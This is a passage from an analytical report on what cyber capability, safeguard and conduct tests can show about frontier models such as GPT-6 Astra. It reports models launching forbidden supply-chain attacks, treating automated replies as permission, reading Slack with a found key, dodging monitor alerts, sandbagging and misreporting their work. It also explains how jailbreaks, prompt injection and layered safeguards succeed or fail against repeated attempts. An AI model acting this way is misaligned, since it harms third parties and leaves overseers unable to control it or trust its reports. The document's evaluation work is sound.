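Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody fixes it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the immediate problem may be models finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk to anyone slow to install it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, not days. The same model might therefore make a well-staffed bank safer and a hospital with old, unpatchable equipment less safe.

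Defenders benefit most if they get a capable model before attackers do. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the leading closed models. Until then, developers can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But governments can take that head start away. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and users in allied governments lost access without warning.

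Defenders' experience could also supply some of the evidence that ranges can't. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes efforts to test leading models in the government's own cyber defence, because evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding. Live networks have the users, old software and security staff that AISI's ranges lack. If defenders recorded which attacks their staff noticed and how quickly they responded, evaluators could use a measured detection rate instead of an invented one.

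## Which claims about a model's capability can the tests support?

Until evaluators have measured detection rates from live networks, developers must argue mostly from test scores. Their simplest option is an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for hacking. The template came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Developers were already relying on this argument when they cited low test scores as a reason to release a model, and Goemans and colleagues wanted to make each step explicit.

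### AISI's template

The top claim is that the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. No test can settle a claim that broad, so the developer narrows it in two ways. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, and works only if the parts together cover the whole claim. *Substitution* replaces a claim about the world with a similar one that a test can check. For example, "the model can't find flaws in a power grid's software" might become "the model scored below a set level on these puzzles". This works only if the puzzles represent the real task. Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

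In Goemans and colleagues' main example, a "technical non-expert" uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. This combination of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target is a *risk model*. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the next level of skill, which they call a cybersecurity apprentice. They recommend starting with the "easiest" risk models, which need the least skill, because an AI model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

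The developer then chooses *proxy tasks* to stand in for the real attack. In the example, these are two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Ideally, the developer sets the pass marks based on how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. Evaluators then bring out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could, and show that it still scores below the pass marks.

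| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has covered both familiar and new kinds of attack | Tests for familiar attacks; monitoring and a withdrawal plan for new ones | Harm may come too fast, the developer may not want to withdraw the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight one |
| The chosen risk models include the easiest dangerous attacks | Expert analysis and outside review | Some attack methods are secret |
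| Failing the proxy tasks means the model can't help with the real attack | Expert opinion and trials with people | The developer may pick tasks the model does badly on, or volunteers may be less determined than attackers |
| Evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Records of their methods, further training and independent review | Attackers may have better tools or training data, or the model may sandbag |
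| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results and a check for errors | The scoring may be wrong, or there may be too few runs |

More testing can fix some of these weaknesses, but it can't show that the developer has thought of everything. Goemans and colleagues assume several claims of completeness, including that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score could be too low. They say this kind of uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

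The template also treats each claim as either true or false. If an argument depends on ten claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, assuming the doubts are independent. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could attach probabilities to claims.

AISI called the template a proof of concept and said a full safety case would also need evidence about the developer, such as its safety culture and staff training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a simpler sketch of an inability argument and warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems.

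Two of the template's judgements are now out of date. Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of 2024 were very unlikely to be able to sandbag, but GPT-6 Astra can do so undetected when told to. They also left out attacks that a model carries out on its own, which they considered speculative.

### Which models can still pass

Developers can no longer use this argument in its original form for the leading models. The template's example requires that the model can't make a non-expert as effective as an apprentice, but models now complete simulated company attacks that would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI has treated its leading models as at least "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, since February 2026. It has since retired two of its tests for that level because its models had saturated them.

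When AISI announced its work on safety cases, it said capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities.

The argument can still work for weaker models. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the model was below Amazon's critical cyber threshold. Nova 2.0 Lite scored over 85% on general tests of security knowledge, but its gains over an earlier model on Cybench came mainly from the easier puzzles. In one challenge, it identified the flaw and the value in memory it had to change but never produced a working exploit.

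Testers also used Hack The Box, a platform with practice networks for hackers. They ran the model alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, then had a person work with it. Including a person makes the test more informative, because a real attacker could also correct the model's mistakes. The conclusion is plausible, since a model that struggles to exploit the flaw in a puzzle is far from able to exploit valuable new flaws.

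The argument still has gaps. Krishna and colleagues describe the threshold in one place as help for a non-expert and elsewhere as help for a moderately skilled attacker. A model could be useless to a novice but valuable to someone who can finish its incomplete exploits, so the two thresholds need separate evidence. They also don't say how many Hack The Box attempts the conclusion is based on. The two outside reviewers they name covered other risks, not hacking.

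Developers can also make an inability argument for a higher threshold, as OpenAI in effect did when it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical. This is harder because the model can already do many of the things an attack requires, and the developer has to show that it can't do the rest.

### What a run of failures proves

If a model fails all *n* independent runs, the highest success rate that evaluators can't rule out with 95% confidence is:

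upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten runs of a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26% per run. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which is more runs than most evaluators attempt on a cyber range.

Even a 5% success rate is useful to an attacker who can retry. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The NCSC estimates that one attempt at a simulated company attack costs £65, so 100 attempts would cost £6,500.

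Successes can also leave a model's true success rate uncertain. After one success in ten runs, the true rate could be as low as 0.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are much more informative, because they put its success rate on that network above about 78%.

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. If the scaffold lacks a tool the task requires, all ten runs will fail for the same reason, and the last nine will add almost no information. Runs can also affect each other directly, as when AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had created.

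Differences between tasks matter even more. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks five times each and always fails. Treating these as 100 independent runs gives an upper bound of 3% on its success rate. But a model often succeeds repeatedly at one task and never at another, as o1 did on Cybench, so the evaluators have learned about only 20 tasks. Even if they chose the tasks at random from all attacks of that kind, the model might be able to do up to 14% of those attacks.

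Evaluators can only use tasks they can build, run safely and score, which aren't a random sample of all possible attacks. Even if a model failed a thousand tasks against Windows networks, evaluators would learn little about its ability to attack phones, because no formula can extend a result to a kind of task that nobody tested.

An attacker's attempts may not be independent. Suppose a model always breaks into 5% of companies and never into the rest. An attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen companies has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, but one who picks a single company at random and tries it 100 times has only a 5% chance. Both attackers average a 5% success rate per attempt, so evaluators also need to know whether failures come from chance or from the target.

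The same reasoning limits what we can learn from Irregular's hardest tests. GPT-6 Astra solved none of its Elite challenges, but there were only seven. If they were a random sample of similar targets, the model might still be able to break into up to 35% of those targets.

### How OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer combines different kinds of test evidence. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can produce either zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

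*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reports that OpenAI concluded the day before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. This meant only that OpenAI could no longer argue that the model fell short of that level. OpenAI still began tightening its controls, which was sensible because waiting for proof could have left a Critical model underprotected.

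On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model met the threshold, citing three main pieces of evidence.

The first test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

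Most earlier benchmarks record only success or failure. ExploitBench has 16 separate goals arranged in five tiers:

1. run the flawed code
2. trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash
3. read and change memory inside V8's sandbox
4. read and change memory outside the sandbox
5. take control of the program and run the attacker's own code.

Programs check whether the agent met each goal. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The agent can't pass by claiming success, and no AI judge has to interpret what it did.

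In May 2026 Lee and Brumley reported that eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's scaffold. Claude Mythos Preview, which wasn't publicly available, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

The 100% score on ExploitBench is impressive but weaker evidence of capability than it looks. OpenAI counts the best of five attempts at each flaw, so the model may still fail on some attempts. Memorised flaws may also have inflated the score, and the benchmark tests V8 on its own, without some of the protections of a complete browser. Most importantly for the threshold, ExploitBench gives the agent a known flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one by itself.

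### The fresh V8 flaws

OpenAI's second piece of evidence came from a newer version of the benchmark, which contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The agents had to run their own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol often ran out of turns, which lowered its score. With looser limits it reached 11.5%, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead from about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's score to a little over three times. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra would also have scored higher with looser limits. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better on these flaws, but the size of its lead depends on the test setup.

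Memorisation can't be blamed for the whole fall from 100% to 39%, because the two scores are calculated differently. The original benchmark uses the best of five attempts, while 39% must be an average over repeated attempts, since one pass-or-fail result for each of 20 flaws could only give a multiple of 5%. If the model had a 39% chance on every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time. The real best-of-five figure would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on particular tasks. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's constraints.

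GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days during this test. These vulnerabilities are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the score is, because nobody had told the model about them.

### The expert-led tests

The third piece of evidence came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's own experts supervised the model as it looked for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating system kernel. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research. The model had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents that could share the work.

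After 29 hours, GPT-6 Astra had a series of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

In the operating system test, the model found several unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September says the model combined multiple flaws to do this, but the system card published two days later says it used one. Either would be a serious attack, though combining several flaws generally takes more skill.

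These tests show that the model can compromise hardened software with very little human help. In the browser test, people noticed that protections were missing and told the model to continue. That is much less help than showing it where to look, but without it the model might have stopped after attacking the easier build.

### Were there "many hardened systems"?

OpenAI's strongest evidence that its model can attack hardened targets covers one browser and one operating system. The launch announcement refers to "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems", but the system card describes only one successful attack on each type of target. OpenAI says it ran "several" such evaluations but not how many targets the model attempted, so we can't calculate a success rate.

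OpenAI has broader evidence from less protected software. In its Sandbox Bench, the model broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those used in the company's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI uses this test to find weaknesses in its first layer of defence, and says other barriers would still contain an attacker who got through.

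Irregular also reported successful attacks on databases, browsers and phones. On one up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. But Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's successful browser attack doesn't necessarily contradict this. OpenAI gave the model web access and many subagents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two organisations may also have used different targets and different standards for "fully hardened".

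The tests show that GPT-6 Astra could find zero-days in many real systems and compromise at least two hardened ones, but not that it could compromise many hardened ones. OpenAI had to infer that from two detailed successes and a larger number against easier targets. The inference seems reasonable for deciding on protections, because wrongly rating a model Critical restricts useful work, whereas missing a Critical model could allow severe attacks.

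GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy in November added some support for the second condition but didn't establish it, because nobody was defending that network.

### How other developers word their thresholds

The same test results could lead to a different decision at another company. The table compares OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's as of February 2026, as reported in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

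| Developer | What the model must be able to do | What evaluators would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | That its successes extend to "many" hardened systems, or that its attack is new |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | That the improvement is "significant", whether the model works alone or with a person |
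| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | How much the model helps, how often attackers would use it, and how much damage would follow |

GPT-6 Astra's browser exploits closely match one of Anthropic's examples. They are less conclusive under OpenAI's wording because they involve only one target. Google DeepMind's wording would also require evaluators to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much harm they would do.

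The tests only partly match the two companies' wording. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley access to Mythos Preview for ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing but not the discovery of new flaws. Google DeepMind's work on where AI could cut attackers' costs helps show how much a model assists attackers, but not how much extra harm would result.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what "significant" help or "state of the art" security means, or on how much evidence they need to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Numbers would make some thresholds easier to test. Magic, an AI developer, defines one of its thresholds as at least a tenfold reduction in a malicious expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Evaluators could compare the cost of finding flaws with and without the model, although they would still have to choose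 which flaws to count.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should use probabilities and shouldn't depend on capability tests alone. They propose combining test results with other evidence in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities pointing to it, and new evidence about one quantity changes the estimates for others.

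An invented network has three quantities: whether a model can carry out a certain attack, whether it fails all its tests, and whether a severe attack happens within a year. Before testing, experts think there is a 20% chance that the model can carry out the attack. They expect a 10% chance of a severe attack if it can and a 1% chance if it can't, so the overall risk of a severe attack is 2.8%.

The model then fails ten runs. A capable model that succeeds one time in ten would do this about 35% of the time, while an incapable one would always do it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is capable:

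(0.20 × 0.35) / (0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 8%

The estimated risk of a severe attack falls to about 1.7%. It can't fall below 1% however many tests the model fails, because that part of the risk doesn't depend on the model having this ability.

If the network also includes a 30% chance that the evaluators' setup was so poor that even a capable model would always fail, the ten failures become weaker evidence. The probability that the model is capable then falls only to about 12%, and the estimated risk is 2.1%. An evaluator can use the network this way to see whether better elicitation would reduce the uncertainty more than extra runs would.

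Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing. They consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, and the automation and number of attacks, and how it helps defenders. Reports of real attacks and expert judgement can then inform the parts a benchmark can't measure.

The main weakness of such a network is that many of its probabilities would be guesses. Experts have little data on how often people will misuse a new model, and they might leave out an important route to harm. Goemans and colleagues preferred a qualitative threshold because they thought a numerical one would suggest more precision than the evidence allowed. A network is therefore more useful for finding which assumptions matter most than for certifying that a risk is below, say, 2%. If changing one guess from 10% to 30% reverses the decision, the developer knows to investigate that estimate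 next.

### Grading the claims

The table grades five kinds of claim by how well capability tests can support them.

| Claim | Example | Support | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has shown an ability | GPT-6 Astra compromised a stable browser release | Strong | Reviewers find that a person supplied the key steps, or that the target lacked its normal protections |
| One model is better than another | GPT-6 Astra exploits new V8 flaws more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | Good on the same tasks, if neither model runs short of turns or tokens | The lead disappears with larger budgets or on tasks neither model has seen |
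| The model has crossed a threshold | GPT-6 Astra is Critical under OpenAI's framework | Moderate, because it depends on the meaning of "many" and "hardened" | Further tests show that its successes don't extend beyond a few hardened targets |
| The model remains below a threshold | Nova 2.0 Lite is below Amazon's critical level | Moderate if the model is far below; weak if it is close | The model reaches the threshold in any setup that an attacker could afford |
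| The model poses no cyber risk | Nobody could use the model to cause harm, and it would cause none by itself | None from capability tests alone | Any route to harm that the tests didn't cover |

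## What can tests of safeguards and conduct support?

OpenAI's case that GPT-6 Astra is safe has to rest on the protections around the model and on how the model behaves, because OpenAI can't claim that the model is unable to attack well-defended systems. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating, it required its safeguards to prevent malicious users from carrying out the kinds of attack that define the Critical level, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorization.

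In a safeguard argument, the developer points to skilled testers who couldn't get the model to help them. As in an inability argument, failed attempts are limited evidence, because someone else may try a better method.

### What a safeguard test involves

The value of a safeguard test depends on who attacks, how long they have, what they know, and what counts as a successful attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra using internal and external testers and AI models that search for jailbreaks. It also retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. Repeating old attacks can show that a safeguard has got worse, but can't reveal weaknesses that nobody knew about.

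Testers who know how a classifier works, or can see which layer blocked them, should get past the safeguards sooner than an outsider would, so the result is more convincing if the safeguards hold anyway. If the testers do get through, the time they took is a rough guide to how long an attacker would need.

AISI has measured how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is still less than a working day, and the figure isn't specific to hacking.

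A jailbreak that produces one harmful answer is less serious than one that works on almost any request. In its tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI scores replies by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request. It is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Until developers share such a system, nobody can fairly compare jailbreak counts across companies.

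By December 2025, testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system AISI had tested. Automated attackers have also found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI then had to cover in its cyber safeguards.

### Turning testing effort into a risk estimate

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post AISI published in May 2025, gives an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Such a case needs a way to estimate the harm attackers might do based on the effort testers spent. The following invented example shows how that could work.

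Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to use a model to attack a company. Each has a 2% chance of success without the model and 10% with its full help, so an unprotected model would add 80 successful attacks a year. Testers find that a jailbreak takes about 40 hours of skilled work, and the developer estimates that 5% of the would-be attackers have the skill and patience for this. By that estimate, 50 people get the model's full help, and the model adds four successful attacks a year.

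This assumes that everyone who finds a jailbreak keeps it secret. If someone publishes one, every would-be attacker can use it until the developer fixes it.

| Invented scenario | People with a working jailbreak in a year | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 80 |
| Safeguards, and nobody shares a jailbreak | 50 | 4 |
| Four shared jailbreaks, each fixed in two days | About 71 | About 6 |
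| Four shared jailbreaks, each fixed in two weeks | About 196 | About 16 |

In this example, how quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak matters as much as how hard the first jailbreak was to find. OpenAI plans to have a rapid-response team available around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. A developer could cite such a team's record as evidence in a safety case, and would have to revise the risk estimate if fixes became slower or outsiders began finding jailbreaks in four hours instead of 40.

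The 5% is the least well-supported number in the example, because testers can measure their own hours but not how many criminals would put in the same effort. If 20% would, the model adds 16 successful attacks a year even when nobody shares a jailbreak. Attackers may also have an AI agent do the search, as OpenAI's testers do, and completing 40 hours of work would then depend more on their money than on their patience.

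### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold reduction.

The comparison probably overstates the newer model's improvement. The figures probably come from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts described in the OpenAI system card. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Some of the same attackers generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. To check whether the training worked against unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. This is a sensible precaution, but the 91.5% figure combines the two halves.

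An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

(This equals GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate only by coincidence.) The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 99.5%. By this measure GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a persistent attacker would still get past its refusals more than half the time.

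Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 59%. If the model reliably refuses a prompt, sending it ten times is hardly better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better, and one who finds a prompt that works may be able to reuse it. But repeated attempts could also draw the attention of OpenAI, whose model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

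OpenAI has a better test for this, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attacks allowed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those it had trained on.

The security company Gray Swan also counted repeated attempts when it tested *prompt injection*, where instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to take control of an agent. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra would be much less secure if 8.5% of single attempts succeeded, because at least one of 15 independent attempts would then succeed about 74% of the time. A success rate is therefore of little use to a safety case without the number of attempts.

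An attacker who gets past the model's refusals may still be stopped by other safeguards in the finished product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without those safeguards, which include classifiers that check for cyber abuse and a separate system that looks for misuse afterwards. Suppose the classifiers stop 90% of the requests that the model fails to refuse. If the two layers fail independently, 0.85% of attempts get through both, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 8% of the time.

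However, both layers may fail for the same reason. A request that resembles legitimate security work may get past both the model and the classifiers. If the classifiers missed everything the model missed, the chance would go back up to 59%. The refusal rate can't show where the real figure lies between 8% and 59%. To find out, testers have to attack all the layers together.

The 91.5% also doesn't measure the risk from trusted users. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first, and then more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. These users need the model to help with tasks it would refuse for others, so assurance depends more on whom OpenAI admits and whether criminals can steal their accounts.

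The figure also does not carry over to the next model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model refuses in high-risk cases. A developer who had relied on the previous model's refusal rate would have missed the problem.

### Two conduct tests with opposite results

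Refusals don't protect against harm that a model causes when nobody has made a harmful request. The incidents in July prompted both OpenAI and AISI to test what GPT-6 Astra does when a forbidden shortcut would help it. GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but much worse in AISI's. The AISI percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

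| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Some of the hardest ExploitGym problems | Difficult simulated hacking challenges, after earlier attempts had failed |
| Forbidden shortcut | Break into a planted service near the target | Attack an open-source project through an internet connection that seems to be on by accident |
| Work the shortcut takes | About as much as an easier ExploitGym problem | Getting malicious code into the project, sometimes with fake identities |
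| Safeguards against misuse | Not active | Cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-6 Astra | No attempts | Completed an attack in 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempted an attack in 56% of runs | Completed an attack in 6.3% of runs |

Other sources give different decoy results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, while ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) gives 48%. The lower figure may include other reasoning settings. All three sources report that GPT-6 Astra never attacked a decoy, so the difference doesn't affect the ranking.

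GPT-6 Astra could break into a decoy when OpenAI told it to, so lack of skill doesn't explain the zero result. OpenAI's training against cheating seems to have carried over to infrastructure around the target, but it may not have carried over as well to an outside software project, where the shortcut looks less like cheating on a test.

How the models handled permission could also explain part of the difference. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. Asking for permission seems to make a model safer only if the model waits for a real answer.

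GPT-6 Astra's greater skill may have helped it finish attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have abandoned. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity overall, whether or not the attacks were completed.

AISI considers GPT-6 Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the test. Other language models wrote all the responses to GPT-6 Astra's commands, and it sometimes spotted their mistakes. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger to real projects. But AISI concluded from its transcripts and earlier incidents that the model could attempt the same attack outside a simulation.

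### Reconciling 29.2% with 60 of 499

The system card was published more than three weeks before AISI's post and gives a lower rate for AISI's test, 12% (60 of 499 runs), when the instructions didn't mention internet access.

The later figure of 29.2% must come from a different set of runs than the card's 12%, because a stricter definition of an attack can't explain the increase. If the card's figure covers every kind of unsanctioned attack, completed supply-chain attacks could account for at most 12% of the same runs. If it covers only completed attacks, the two rates should match.

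Both later percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed three. If that inferred sample size is right, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from about 18% to 43%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 12%. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, and AISI may have changed the scenarios, the instructions or the simulator. Neither source explains the difference. The two results are best treated as rates for two versions of a test, so their average would not estimate the rate for either version.

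They do agree that clear instructions make attacks less common. After AISI rewrote the rules to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra attacked only occasionally. Even occasional attacks may be too many for a model with many users. At the system card's rate of 2 in 500 with clearer instructions, a million similar runs would include about 4,000 attacks, although very few real tasks resemble this one.

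### What the conduct tests can support

Together, the tests support the claim that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack the infrastructure around a hard hacking task. AISI's examples are enough to refute the broader claim that Astra reliably stays within its authority.

OpenAI's own wider tests are consistent with this. In one, each model encountered a barrier during a task, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so much less often, but still in 19% of runs. Most of the situations were low-stakes.

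The simulated coding work that OpenAI used to compare the two models gives a better idea of how often serious misbehaviour might occur on routine tasks. A monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once in every 1,600. In one case, the model was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read the company's Slack messages without permission. The rate applies to OpenAI employees' tasks, so it can't be used to predict what the model would do for the public, or on a hacking task it couldn't solve.

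Because AISI and OpenAI left safeguards out of their conduct tests, a developer also needs evidence that monitoring would stop a bad action. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra try to sabotage copies of the company's internal services and hide what it was doing. A specialised monitor that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt. The production system was less dependable, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority rating that alerts the security team immediately.

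Even a correct alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. For GPT-6 Astra's public release, OpenAI added monitors that can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, the user may then get a chance to review the action. This review could prevent an honest user's agent from doing damage, but it wouldn't stop a malicious user.

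### The model OpenAI didn't release

Conduct tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a few weeks before its planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, that it sometimes misreported what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it described its work to users.

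The failure was partly a side effect of GPT-6.1 Astra being less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful in a coding agent, but it can also lead the agent to keep going when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra but doesn't explain whether the new model came from the shelved one.

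OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it takes these tests seriously, because it had a strong commercial reason to launch on time. The decision is much weaker evidence that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is safe. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more evaluation awareness, which makes good results less convincing. The omissions resemble one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. They may be much milder, but the reports on the shelved model give neither its scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

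### How long restricted access protects

Restricting GPT-6 Astra protects people only while attackers can't get similar abilities elsewhere. In its July study, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four months on narrow cyber tasks and seven months on cyber ranges. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If the same lag applies, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. Defenders may have less time than that, because many of them didn't get full access at release.

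The estimated lag could be too long or too short. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have moved further ahead since then. The seven-month figure is also less certain than the four-month one because it comes from only a few ranges.

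Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, offers a partial check on AISI's estimate. The British and American institutes tested it jointly, and NIST published the results. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind on this range, which is within AISI's estimate.

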